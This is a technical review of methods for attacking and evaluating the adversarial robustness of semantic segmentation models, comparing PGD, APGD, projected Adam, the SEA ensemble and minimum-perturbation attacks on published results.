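
A weak attack can distort the ranking of models as well as their scores, because it overstates some models' robustness more than others'. On Pascal VOC, increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered DDC-AT's score by 18 points and PGD3-AT's by only 6. A ten-step comparison therefore reflects both how robust each model is and how slowly PGD makes progress against it. No rule of thumb corrects for this, since the ten-step attack overstated DDC-AT's robustness more on Pascal VOC and PGD3-AT's more on the other dataset.

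A hundred steps were not enough either. On Cityscapes, PGD3-AT still had an mIoU of 9.29% after 40 steps and lost more than half of that over the next 60. Stronger attacks have since reduced DDC-AT's mIoU to almost zero on both datasets at this budget.

### Why a fixed step stalls

PGD can overshoot the best setting because it moves every colour value by the full step at every iteration. Suppose the loss is highest when a certain colour value is 105, and the search starts at 100 with steps of 2. The value rises to 106, then alternates between 104 and 106 for as long as the attack runs. A smaller step would get closer to 105 but would need more iterations to cross the budget. In a segmentation attack, hundreds of thousands of colour values do this at once, and the best setting for each depends on the others.

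The best fixed step size also varies between studies. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) tested steps from the whole budget down to a seventy-fifth of it on small-image classifiers, and found that a tenth of the budget worked best on average for ℓ∞ attacks. Croce and Hein compared six versions of PGD on 43 classifiers. The version that was most often strongest used a step of a quarter of the budget with momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next. In segmentation, Gu and colleagues used a third of the budget.

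More iterations do not make up for a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes, from twice the perturbation budget down to a hundredth of it, on four adversarially trained classifiers. Every run levelled off at a lower loss than their own method reached.

### How APGD sets the step

That method is Auto-PGD, or APGD. The user chooses only the number of iterations. One update has two parts:

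z = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)) ),

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ).

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move. The step size η starts at 2ε, enough to move a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. The early iterations therefore explore the whole budget, and the later ones refine the best point found.

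APGD decides when to shorten the step at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the first stretch is the longest. At each checkpoint the algorithm halves η if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

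After halving the step, APGD continues from the perturbation with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8/255, the step starts at 16/255 and falls to about 0.06/255 if APGD halves it at all eight checkpoints. In the example above, the colour value could then settle at 105.

The checkpoints are fractions of the iteration budget, so a longer run explores for longer. Croce and Hein observed that with more iterations the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. A 300-iteration run stopped at iteration 100 is therefore a weaker attack than a run planned for 100 iterations, so an evaluator cannot infer the results of shorter attacks from the curve of a longer one.

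For classifiers, the gain is modest. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 models. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD, compared with 54.84% under the best single PGD version. Most of the models where APGD did worse had defences that masked gradients, and on those the extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best.

Flaws in the loss also affect APGD, because it measures progress by the loss alone. With plain cross-entropy, the loss can keep rising on pixels that are already misclassified. The first condition then never triggers, and the step size stays large while the number of misclassified pixels hardly changes.

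### Projected Adam

Adam, an optimiser from neural network training, offers another way to adapt the step. It keeps two running averages for each colour value, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v), and moves the value by

α · m / √v,

apart from small corrections. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the ratio is close to 1 in size and the value moves by about α. If the gradient keeps changing sign, as it does for a value bouncing around its best setting, the positive and negative terms in m cancel while v stays large, and the movement shrinks. Projected Adam clips the result back into the budget after each update. Unlike APGD, it never checks whether the loss has gone up.

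In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) compared projected Adam with fixed-step PGD, using the same cross-entropy loss. They attacked six PSPNets on Cityscapes at a budget of 0.03. Going from 6 to 120 PGD iterations cut the DDC-AT model's mIoU from 28.70% to 14.28%. Replacing PGD with projected Adam, also with 120 iterations, cut it further to 12.96%, which was Adam's largest gain over PGD on any of the six models. Adam was stronger than PGD on five models, but by 0.2 points or less on three of them, and slightly weaker on the sixth.

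Changing the attack's objective had a far larger effect. Halmosi and Jelasity also ran an attack that combines cross-entropy with a second term, which pushes the network's internal features towards a random vector. With the same optimiser and 120 iterations, this attack left DDC-AT with an mIoU of 0.53%. On a PSPNet trained only on perturbed images, the combined objective was weaker than cross-entropy alone, leaving an mIoU of 13.79% compared with 11.19%.

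Whether projected Adam is better than APGD for segmentation remains unclear. Halmosi and colleagues ran both on the same models in 2024 but with different losses. Projected Adam with cross-entropy was the stronger combination on a DeepLabv3 trained on SegPGD images. On a DeepLabv3 trained on PGD images, APGD with the Jensen-Shannon loss was stronger, reducing image-wise mIoU to 17.2%, compared with 20.7% for projected Adam with cross-entropy.

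### Restarts and radius reduction

To guard against a bad starting point, attacks on classifiers often run several times from different random points and keep the worst result for each image. For a fixed amount of computation, restarts make each run shorter. For example, splitting 300 iterations across three runs leaves 100 for each.

Croce and colleagues made better use of the same number of iterations by starting the attack with a larger ε than allowed and then shrinking it. In early experiments, their segmentation attacks sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used, but a larger ε eventually brought accuracy down to zero. They concluded that the gradients were informative and that the attacks were failing for some other reason.

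*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) introduced the idea for attacks on classifiers under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all changes instead of the largest one. The perturbations with the highest loss tend to lie on the edges and corners of the permitted region, and a search may need many iterations to find them. They are easier to reach in a larger region because they lie in its interior. The attack ran with a radius of 3ε, then 2ε, then ε.

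For segmentation, Croce and colleagues use radii of 2ε, 1.5ε and ε in three successive stages, and divide the iterations between them in the ratio 3:3:4. With 300 iterations and a budget of 8/255, APGD runs for 90 iterations at 16/255, 90 at 12/255 and 120 at 8/255. Each stage starts from the previous result, clipped to the new budget. For example, if a colour value started at 100 and reached 113 in the first stage, the second stage would begin by clipping it to 112. If it were still above 108 when the second stage ended, the third would begin by clipping it to 108. The final perturbation stays within the real budget, so the measured score is a valid upper bound.

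They compared radius reduction with two alternatives that used the same amount of compute, a single run of 300 iterations at constant ε and three restarts of 100. They attacked their adversarially trained UPerNet on Pascal VOC at 8/255 and 12/255. Radius reduction gave the lowest accuracy for almost every loss, with large gains at 12/255, and the lowest mIoU in all cases. All three schemes used APGD, so these gains came on top of adaptive step sizes.

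### The same losses under two optimisers

In their main comparison, Croce and colleagues ran their own losses with APGD and radius reduction, but ran SegPGD and CosPGD with fixed step sizes. They had no public code for either attack, so they re-implemented both. They chose the step sizes by a small search at 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated to the other budgets. Two years later, Matyasko and colleagues ran all these losses on the same released models with APGD and radius reduction. Both papers used 300 iterations. Comparing their results gives an estimate of how much the optimiser contributed. The figures are the pixels left correct on the UPerNet at 12/255.

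| Loss | Croce and colleagues | Matyasko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 56.6% (fixed step) | 34.6% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% (fixed step) | 35.9% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% | 31.5% |

The numbers come from two papers, so differences in code or image handling could in principle explain the gaps. The last two rows are a control, because both papers ran those losses with the same scheme. The two papers' results for those losses agree within 0.2 points here and within 0.7 points in all nine settings they share on adversarially trained models, so other differences between the set-ups must be small.

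CosPGD's 22-point drop may not all be due to the optimiser, because Croce and colleagues' version of it used a sigmoid in place of the softmax. This substitution does not affect SegPGD, which dropped by 9 points. Step-size control and radius reduction changed together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to those 9 points.

The effect varied with the model and the budget. On the same UPerNet, SegPGD's result did not change at 4/255 and dropped by 1.2 points at 8/255. On the Segmenter for ADE20K, the drops were 1.8, 4.2 and 7.0 points at the three budgets. On the UPerNet for ADE20K, they never exceeded 0.2 points, so the fixed step was already adequate there. The two largest drops came at 12/255, where Croce and colleagues had extrapolated the step size.

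These differences are large enough to reverse the ranking of losses. Across the nine shared settings, Croce and colleagues found the Jensen-Shannon loss stronger than SegPGD on accuracy in six and equal in three. With the same optimiser for both, SegPGD was stronger in five, equal in three and weaker in one. Masked cross-entropy's lead on the Pascal VOC model at 12/255 shrank from 13.8 points to 4.4.

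The original comparison was a fair test of the complete old attacks against the complete new ones. It could not show that the new losses were better, because the optimiser had also changed. Researchers who propose a new loss should run the old ones with the same optimiser, number of iterations and starting radius, as Matyasko and colleagues did. Otherwise, some of the reported improvement may come from the optimiser rather than the loss.

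### How many iterations are enough

Croce and colleagues chose 300 iterations for their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) after testing different numbers. SEA runs three losses separately and combines their worst results. On the Pascal VOC UPerNet, accuracy and mIoU fell substantially between 50 and 300 iterations. Increasing the iterations from 300 to 500 lowered both by only about 0.1 points, at both 8/255 and 12/255.

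Such a plateau shows that extra iterations would help the attack little, but the attack still may not have found the worst perturbation. At 12/255, SEA levelled off with 28.1% of pixels correct, while the combination of several Tsallis losses left 27.2% correct on the same model. Changing the losses therefore reduced accuracy about nine times as much as adding 200 iterations per loss. The plateau was also observed with only one model and one optimiser, and an attack with a fixed step size may level off at a much higher accuracy.

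The random starting point made little difference. Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three seeds, and the standard deviation was at most 0.4 points for every loss, budget and metric. This fits with the finding that restarts helped little, although an average over more than a thousand images can hide larger changes on individual ones. Stable results also don't show that the attack is strong, since a search that gets stuck in the same way each time will keep giving the same inflated score.

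The variation between seeds is more useful for judging small differences between attacks. Matyasko and colleagues used one random start for each attack. In 13 of the 16 settings where TsallisPGD was best or tied for best on accuracy, its lead over the next attack was 0.2 points or less, so a different seed could plausibly have changed the winner in many of those settings.

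## Combining several attacks into a worst case

An evaluator can run several attacks and keep the lowest result without deciding which attack is strongest, since every attack within the budget gives an upper bound on robustness. Keeping the worst result for each image separately gives a tighter bound. Suppose one attack leaves 20% of pixels correct in one image and 80% in another, and a second attack does the reverse. Each averages 50%, but choosing the more damaging perturbation for each image lowers the average to 20%.

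The best attack depends on the perturbation budget and the model. Croce and colleagues compared losses on six adversarially trained segmentation models. The Jensen-Shannon loss lowered pixel accuracy more than masked cross-entropy on all six models at 4/255, but less on all six at 12/255. At 8/255, Jensen-Shannon was stronger on three models, masked cross-entropy was stronger on two, and they tied on the sixth.

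The differences can be far larger when the attacks have less in common. Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks at 8/255 on a DeepLabv3 model trained on Cityscapes with DDC-AT. The model's mIoU, averaged over images, was 49.6% on clean data, 45.3% under one attack and 0.6% under another. An evaluator who used only the weaker of these two attacks would have concluded that attacks barely affect the model.

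### How SEA works

AutoAttack made per-image worst cases standard for classifiers, and the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) does the same for segmentation. In its 2024 version, it works as follows:

1. Attack each test image three times, using APGD with radius reduction for 300 iterations each time. The three runs use masked cross-entropy, its class-balanced version and the Jensen-Shannon loss.
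2. Run the model on the three perturbed images and count the true positives, false positives and false negatives for each class.
3. To get the accuracy, keep the perturbation that leaves the fewest correct pixels in each image.
4. To get the mIoU, search separately for the combination of perturbations that gives the lowest mIoU over the whole test set.

The last two steps can select different perturbations for the same image. SEA's accuracy and mIoU are therefore separate worst cases, and there may be no single set of perturbed images that produces both.

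SEA's losses have changed since it first appeared. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) described it in a preprint, *Robust Semantic Segmentation*, with four losses. Two were masked cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon. Another was SegPGD's loss, which the preprint calls "balanced" because it balances correct pixels against misclassified ones, not one class against another. The last was a masked spherical loss,

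L = −1[predicted class = y] · u_y / ‖u‖₂,

which lowers the correct class's logit relative to the length of the whole logit vector. The 2024 version dropped the SegPGD and spherical losses and added the class-balanced one. The preprint also had no separate search for mIoU. It computed mIoU from the perturbations that gave the lowest accuracy. Two papers that both report SEA results may therefore have run different attacks, and Halmosi and colleagues used the four-loss version.

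### Why mIoU is harder to combine

The worst case for accuracy is simple because each image contributes its correct pixels to the total independently of the others. If a_k(i) is the share of pixels left correct in image i by attack k, and there are I images of equal size, the combined score is

(1/I) Σᵢ min over k of a_k(i),

and no choice of perturbations from the same attacks can give a lower one.

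Class-wise mIoU is computed over the whole dataset rather than image by image, so an evaluator looking for the worst case has to compare combinations of perturbations across all images. With three perturbations for each of the 1,449 images in the Pascal VOC validation set, there are 3¹⁴⁴⁹ combinations, a number with 692 digits.

A small example shows the difficulty. Take two images, each with 50 road pixels and 50 building pixels, and two attacks:

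- Attack A makes the model label all the road in image 1 as building, and all the building in image 2 as road.
- Attack B makes it label all the building in image 1 as road, and 40 of the 50 road pixels in image 2 as building.

| Image 1 | Image 2 | Road IoU | Building IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50/150 = 33.3% | 50/150 = 33.3% | 33.3% |
| B | B | 60/150 = 40.0% | 50/140 = 35.7% | 37.9% |
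| A | B | 10/100 = 10.0% | 100/190 = 52.6% | 31.3% |
| B | A | 100/200 = 50.0% | 0/100 = 0% | 25.0% |

Image 1 has an accuracy of 50% and an mIoU of 25% under either attack, but the choice of attack for it still affects the overall mIoU. If the evaluator uses A on image 2, switching image 1 from A to B lowers the overall mIoU from 33.3% to 25.0%, because all the errors then fall on the building class. If the evaluator uses B on image 2, the same switch raises it from 31.3% to 37.9%.

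SEA uses a greedy search. It starts by assigning every image the attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the test set. It then goes through the images in random order, tries the other attacks' perturbations on each one, and switches whenever that lowers the mIoU of the whole set. It repeats this in a new order until a full round fails to lower the mIoU, which usually takes five to ten rounds. The search needs only the pixel counts from step 2, so it takes negligible compute compared with the attacks.

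In the example, the search starts with attack A on both images, which gives an mIoU of 33.3%. If image 1 comes first, the search switches it to B and reaches 25.0%, the lowest possible value. If image 2 comes first, the search switches it to B and stops at 31.3%, because reaching 25.0% would require changing both images at once. Croce and colleagues therefore describe the result as approximate. It is still an upper bound on the worst-case mIoU, and it can never be higher than the mIoU of the best single attack.

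Choosing the worst perturbation for each image can leave class-wise mIoU higher than a single attack would. Halmosi and colleagues keep the perturbation with the lowest mIoU for each image, which gives the exact worst case for image-wise mIoU but not for class-wise mIoU. On two of their models, one attack alone gave a lower class-wise mIoU than all ten combined: 5.34% against 5.37% on a PSPNet, and 6.15% against 6.20% on a DeepLabv3. The gaps are tiny, but a search that started from the best single attack would have avoided them.

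### How much the combination adds

Croce and colleagues built their most robust models with PIR-AT, which initialises the network's backbone from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier before adversarial training on segmentation. The table gives results for their PIR-AT UPerNet on Pascal VOC. For each metric, the best single loss is the one of SEA's three losses that lowered it most.

| Budget | Accuracy, best single loss | Accuracy, SEA | mIoU, best single loss | mIoU, SEA |
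|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.7% | 88.6% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| 8/255 | 73.9% | 71.7% | 38.4% | 34.6% |
| 12/255 | 31.5% | 28.1% | 6.7% | 5.5% |

At 8/255, attacks using the Jensen-Shannon and masked losses left 73.9% and 74.0% of pixels correct. Combining the two left 72.2%, so each must have been stronger on some images. The class-balanced loss was weaker on accuracy, leaving 77.4% of pixels correct, but adding it to the combination still lowered accuracy to 71.7%.

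At the same budget, the Jensen-Shannon loss and the unbalanced masked loss, which ignore class sizes, left mIoUs of 41.3% and 40.6%. Combining just these two gave 35.2%, below the 38.4% from the loss designed to attack mIoU. Much of SEA's advantage on this metric therefore comes from how it selects perturbations after the attacks finish.

That setting is unusually favourable to the ensemble. Across the six adversarially trained models and three budgets, SEA lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points more than the best single loss did. It lowered mIoU by 3.8 points more in that setting and by at most 1.3 points more in the other 17 settings.

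Some of the gain could also come from extra computation, since SEA runs 900 iterations per image and each single-loss attack runs only 300. Croce and colleagues tested restarts, but with 100 iterations each, so their test does not rule this out. A fairer control would run one single-loss attack three times, with 300 iterations each time, and keep the worst result for each image.

TsallisPGD varies its loss during a single run, which takes less compute than combining several attacks. Matyasko and colleagues tested it on the same UPerNet with 300 iterations. The table also includes their combination of several fixed values of q using SEA's procedure. Each cell gives accuracy, then mIoU.

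| Budget | TsallisPGD, one run | Several fixed-q runs combined | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.7% / 64.7% | 88.6% / 64.4% | 88.6% / 64.9% |
| 8/255 | 72.8% / 39.0% | 71.2% / 36.3% | 71.7% / 34.6% |
| 12/255 | 30.7% / 9.7% | 27.2% / 7.3% | 28.1% / 5.5% |

TsallisPGD uses a third of SEA's iterations and comes within 1.1 points of SEA on accuracy at 8/255 and within 2.6 points at 12/255, but it trails by over 4 points on mIoU at both budgets. The combined Tsallis runs beat SEA on accuracy at the two larger budgets but are also weaker than SEA on mIoU there.

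An evaluator could add a TsallisPGD run to SEA. This could not raise the accuracy, because the minimum over four perturbations cannot exceed the minimum over three of them. The mIoU would probably fall, but it might not, because the extra options can lead the greedy search to a different stopping point.

### A battery of ten attacks

SEA varies the loss but uses the same optimiser throughout. If APGD struggles on a particular model, all three runs may fail together. Halmosi and Jelasity had argued in 2023 for evaluating segmentation models with several different, hard attacks, and the larger study by Halmosi and colleagues followed in 2024. Its battery contains:

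- two projected Adam attacks, one with cross-entropy and one with a cosine loss on the logits, each running for 200 iterations with a step size of 2/255
- the four attacks from the first version of SEA
- four minimum-perturbation attacks: ALMAProx, PDPGD, and DAG with two different step sizes.

Minimum-perturbation attacks turn the usual problem round. Instead of doing as much damage as possible within a fixed budget, they look for the smallest perturbation that does a required amount of damage:

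minimise ‖δ‖∞, subject to the model misclassifying, say, 99% of the pixels.

*Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2023) introduces ALMAProx, which looks for the perturbation with the smallest maximum change that makes 99% of pixels wrong. It enforces the 99% requirement through penalty terms in the objective. The size of the largest change is hard to minimise with ordinary gradient descent, because its gradient involves only the colour value that has changed most. ALMAProx therefore alternates between a gradient step, which reduces the penalties, and a "proximal" step, which shrinks the perturbation by cutting its largest changes down to a common level. In the paper's tests, it clearly outperformed DAG and several attacks adapted from classification.

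PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) splits the problem the same way but uses a different optimisation method. It was designed for classifiers, and the segmentation version places a separate constraint on each pixel.

DAG (dense adversary generation) is older and simpler. At each step it follows the gradient from the pixels that the model still classifies correctly. It stops when the model misclassifies all the targeted pixels or when it runs out of iterations. The size of the perturbation is whatever has accumulated by then. Halmosi and colleagues allowed 200 iterations, with step sizes of 0.001 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.26/255 and 0.77/255.

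These perturbations can exceed a given budget, so Halmosi and colleagues cut any larger than 8/255 back to that limit. The result is a valid attack, but not always a strong one. If ALMAProx needs changes of 20/255 to make a model misclassify 99% of an image's pixels, cutting them to 8/255 leaves a perturbation that was not optimised for that size. This matters little on standard models, where tiny changes are enough, but much more on robust ones. A 99% target also means the attack is not optimised to misclassify the last 1% of pixels.

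Combining all ten attacks lowered image-wise mIoU further than the best single attack did, by an amount that varied between models. On the DDC-AT model from the start of this section, the score fell from 0.64% with the best single attack to 0.02% with all ten. It fell from 17.2% to 15.9% on a DeepLabv3 trained entirely on images perturbed by PGD, and from 23.1% to 21.8% on one trained entirely on images perturbed by SegPGD.

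Halmosi and colleagues also tested the smaller of two UPerNets that Croce and colleagues had released, apparently the PIR-AT model in the tables above. At 8/255, the ten attacks together left 71.8% of its pixels correct, while SEA's three attacks left 71.7%. The comparison is rough because Halmosi and colleagues attacked whole images and Croce and colleagues attacked central crops. Still, it suggests that seven more attacks add little on a model that SEA already attacks effectively.

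It is harder to tell which attacks in the battery are responsible for the worst case, because the paper's main text and supplement give different attack names for many of the same numbers. The main text's labels match the order in which the paper's figures list the attacks, so the mistake is probably in the supplement. The combined scores do not depend on the labels.

All ten attacks rely on the model's gradients, as do the three in SEA. AutoAttack also includes a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs and can expose defences that mask their gradients. Croce and colleagues did not include a black-box attack in SEA because designing an effective one for segmentation is a research problem in itself. They warn that SEA may overestimate the robustness of defences that rely on gradient masking.

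### Minimum-norm ensembles for classifiers

A minimum-perturbation attack does not need a budget in advance, so one run can provide scores for every budget at once. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles on this idea in 2026, for image classifiers only. Each attack returns the size of the smallest perturbation it found for an image, and the ensemble keeps the smallest of these, d(x). The robust accuracy at any budget is then

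ρ(ε) = the share of images with d(x) > ε.

Running every attack in the pool at full length gives the lowest such curve, which they call the attack frontier. They score a cheaper ensemble by how closely its curve approaches the frontier:

optimality = (R − area under the ensemble's curve) / (R − area under the frontier).

R is the area if accuracy stayed at its clean level up to the budget where the frontier reaches zero. For example, with an R of 8, an ensemble area of 3 and a frontier area of 2.5, the score is (8 − 3)/(8 − 2.5), or 91%. A score of 100% means only that the ensemble matches the pool, and the whole pool may have missed a smaller perturbation.

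A greedy algorithm divides computation among the attacks, measured in queries, with each forward or backward pass through the model counting as one. It repeatedly assigns more queries to the attack with the largest gain in optimality per extra query, until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000. In the largest ensemble for ℓ∞ attacks, 8,700 of the 12,000 queries go to random restarts, which had helped little in segmentation.

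Scionis and colleagues chose the allocation on 17 classifiers and tested it on 13 others. Over the whole ℓ∞ curve, the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13. At the single perturbation budget where AutoAttack is normally run, the ensemble matched or beat it on only five and left robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. AutoAttack also used fewer queries there, at most 6,691 on any of these models.

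Applying the method to segmentation would require changing how results are recorded as well as which attacks are used. One distance per image is enough for a classifier because its prediction is either right or wrong. A segmentation model gets more pixels wrong as the budget grows, so an evaluator would have to choose a threshold, such as ALMAProx's 99%, to obtain a single distance. With that threshold, an image with 95% of its pixels wrong would count as fully robust. Recording the pixel counts at many budgets would avoid the threshold, but class-wise mIoU would need a new search over combinations at each budget.

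## Comparing an attack with a stronger reference on standard models

An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, but not how far the true robustness lies below it. One way to find out how much an attack tends to miss is to run it on a model where a stronger attack has already shown how much damage is possible. Standard models, which have no defence, are the natural place to start.

### How to run the comparison

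The evaluation attack is the one whose results the evaluator plans to publish. The reference is a stronger attack, such as SEA, which keeps the worst result of three attacks. The comparison has four steps:

1. Take a standard model with the same architecture, dataset and image size as the defended model.
2. Run both attacks on the same images with the same perturbation budget.
3. Score both sets of perturbed images with the same code and the same metric.
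4. Subtract the reference's score from the evaluation attack's score.

If the gap is positive, the evaluation attack overstates that model's robustness by at least that amount. The overstatement may be larger, because the reference attack can also miss damaging perturbations.

Standard models are known to be fragile, so a high score on one under attack indicates a problem with the attack, whereas a high score on a defended model could also mean that the model is robust. Croce and colleagues trained a standard UPerNet on Pascal VOC that labels 93.4% of pixels correctly on clean images. SEA reduced this to 4.9% at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Anyone who measures 60% on that model at the same budget has a weak attack or a bug. The model has no defence that could mask its gradients, so the problem must be in the loss, the optimiser or the code.

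Carlini and colleagues recommended two related checks in 2019. For a new defence, they suggest removing the components meant to provide robustness and attacking what is left. Defences often include other changes, for instance to offset a side effect, and if the stripped model still looks robust, those changes are probably breaking the attack. For a new attack, they suggest trying it on models known to be insecure or deliberately built that way, because it is easy to design an attack that never works. Neither check requires a second attack, but adding a stronger reference attack shows how far the first one falls short, even when the first does a lot of damage.

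A matching standard model may not exist. Halmosi and colleagues could not find standard versions of the two UPerNets they wanted to test, so they trained their own with the original authors' code.

The reference attack can use more computation than the evaluation attack, up to whatever the evaluator has available, because the aim is to measure how much damage the evaluation attack misses. If the aim were to compare the algorithms themselves, SEA's three runs would give it an unfair advantage. If the reference does more damage, running the evaluation attack for longer will show whether it only needed more iterations.

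The table shows the pixels left correct on the standard UPerNet from Croce and colleagues.

| Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | Masked cross-entropy | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 76.6% | 74.0% | 71.2% | 70.0% |
| 0.5/255 | 46.9% | 43.0% | 33.2% | 31.1% |
| 1/255 | 17.2% | 12.9% | 5.9% | 4.9% |

At 0.5/255, CosPGD overstates the model's accuracy by at least 15.8 points and SegPGD by at least 11.9. Masked cross-entropy, one of SEA's components, is never more than 2.1 points weaker than SEA.

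CosPGD was the weakest attack at all three budgets, but this version was a re-implementation with a sigmoid and a fixed step size. When Matyasko and colleagues compared the softmax version with SegPGD on two standard PSPNets at three budgets each, CosPGD left fewer pixels correct than SegPGD did in all six settings. The comparison with a stronger reference therefore tests the code as the evaluator runs it, and a published algorithm can fail because of its implementation. A large gap does not show where the fault is, but it is a reason not to publish scores from that code.

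How an attack compares with a stronger one also depends on the metric. At 0.25/255, the class-balanced masked loss left 76.6% of pixels correct, the same as CosPGD and 6.6 points more than SEA. It left mIoU at 40.3%, against 48.0% for CosPGD and 36.9% for SEA. This loss targets mIoU, so comparing accuracy alone would make it look much weaker than it is at its intended use. An evaluator who plans to report both metrics should compare the attacks on both.

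### Choosing the budget

The two attacks differ only at intermediate budgets, because both leave the clean accuracy unchanged at a budget of zero and reduce a standard model's accuracy to zero once the budget is large enough. On the UPerNet above, SegPGD trails SEA by 4.0 points at 0.25/255, 11.9 at 0.5/255 and 8.0 at 1/255.

The gap closes sooner on an easier target. Matyasko and colleagues attacked a standard PSPNet trained on Cityscapes. The model labels 95.3% of pixels correctly on clean images. The two attacks below differ only in their loss.

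| Budget | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 22.1% | 6.5% | 15.6 points |
| 0.5/255 | 5.3% | 0.2% | 5.1 points |
| 1/255 | 3.9% | 0.0% | 3.9 points |

At 1/255, cross-entropy made the standard model misclassify 96% of pixels, nearly as many as masked cross-entropy did, because the model was so easy to break. On the DDC-AT version of this network, the same budget left 16.2% of pixels correct with cross-entropy and 2.7% with masked cross-entropy. An evaluator who looked only at the standard model's result at 1/255 might miss this gap and decide that cross-entropy is good enough.

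No single budget suits every standard model. At 0.25/255, masked cross-entropy left 6.5% of pixels correct on the Cityscapes PSPNet and 71.2% on the Pascal VOC UPerNet. The evaluator has to try several budgets and use those where both attacks reduce accuracy substantially but neither reduces it to zero. For standard segmentation models, these budgets are usually well below 8/255, the conventional budget for testing robust models.

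In experiments by Halmosi and colleagues, all ten attacks at 8/255 reduced the image-wise mIoU of a standard DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes from 51.2% to 5.5% or less. According to the labels in the paper's main text, DAG with its larger step size left 1.0%, slightly less than the 1.4% left by cross-entropy with projected Adam, so DAG would have passed a comparison at this budget. But on the DDC-AT version of the network, DAG left 20.8%, while projected Adam left 1.1%. A comparison on the standard model at a smaller budget might have revealed DAG's weakness before anyone used it on a defended model.

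### ALMAProx on standard and defended models

An attack that clearly fails on a standard model should not be the only evidence that another model is robust, because it has missed perturbations known to exist on an easy target. A gap of a few points is less conclusive, since the best loss changes with the model and budget. On the standard UPerNet at 0.5/255, the Jensen-Shannon loss left 3.5 points more accuracy than masked cross-entropy, but it was the stronger of the two on the adversarially trained UPerNet at 4/255.

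Passing this comparison is weaker evidence than failing it. One example is ALMAProx, the minimum-perturbation attack that aims to make 99% of the pixels wrong. Croce and colleagues compared it with SEA and with APGD on masked cross-entropy, using 160 random images from Pascal VOC. They ran ALMAProx for 500 iterations with its default settings and masked APGD for 300. For each budget, they counted the images on which an attack could not reach the 99% target.

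On a standard UPerNet, the three attacks gave similar results, with SEA slightly ahead at most budgets. On an adversarially trained version of the same network, their results differed widely. At 32/255, ALMAProx left 77% of the images robust by this measure, while masked APGD left none. Testing ALMAProx only on the standard model would not have revealed how weak it was on the adversarially trained one.

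The sample has only 160 images, but the difference is much too large to be chance, since the standard error on a share of 77% is about 3 points. The 77% needs careful interpretation because the 99% threshold is strict and 32/255 is four times the conventional budget. However, the same criterion applied to both attacks, and ALMAProx was designed to meet it.

Halmosi and colleagues found the same reversal with a different dataset, network and metric. The table shows pixel accuracy on Cityscapes for two DeepLabv3 models, one standard and one trained entirely on images perturbed by PGD. The budget is 8/255.

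| | Standard model | PGD-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.1% | 84.7% |
| ALMAProx | 0.8% | 82.4% |
| Ten attacks combined | 0.0% | 48.4% |

ALMAProx did 99% of the combined damage of the ten attacks on the standard model, but 6% on the PGD-trained model. The inconsistent attack names in this paper do not affect the finding, since the main text and the supplement give the same image-wise mIoU figures for ALMAProx.

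A weakness of this second experiment is that cutting larger perturbations back to 8/255 may have undone much of ALMAProx's effect on the PGD-trained model. That does not explain ALMAProx's result in the first experiment, which only recorded whether it had found a successful perturbation within the budget. Its search must have missed some there, because masked APGD showed that such perturbations existed for every image.

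Neither paper isolates the cause. Carlini and colleagues warn that the attacks they recommend as starting points were designed for standard networks, and that any change to the architecture or training is likely to affect how well they work. They advise tuning an attack for each defence. Tuning might have improved ALMAProx's result on the adversarially trained UPerNet, but the comparison on the standard model gave no sign that it was needed.

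### AttackBench's optimality score

The result of comparing an attack with a single reference depends heavily on which reference the evaluator picks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each attack with the best result from a large pool of attacks. The benchmark covers only image classifiers. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original authors' code, on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet classifiers.

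Each attack gets 2,000 queries per image, so an ordinary gradient attack, which uses two per step, can take 1,000 steps. The benchmark wraps the model in code that counts the queries. When an attack has used them all, the wrapper returns zero gradients, so the search can go no further. The wrapper also saves the best perturbation, because some implementations return the last one even if an earlier one was better.

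The benchmark compares attacks by the size of the smallest successful perturbation they find. Attacks such as PGD need a perturbation budget in advance, so the benchmark runs them ten times on each image. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has bracketed the smallest budget that works, then narrows the bracket. The ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each run gets about 100 iterations.

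For every image, the reference is the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found. AttackBench scores each attack by how close its accuracy curve comes to the pool's, using the area formula that Scionis and colleagues later applied to ensembles. An attack that matches the pool's best result on every image scores 100%, and one that finds no successful perturbation in the relevant range scores 0%. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) explain that they use the whole curve because the success rate at a single budget depends strongly on which budget the evaluator chooses, and an attack can do well at one and badly at another.

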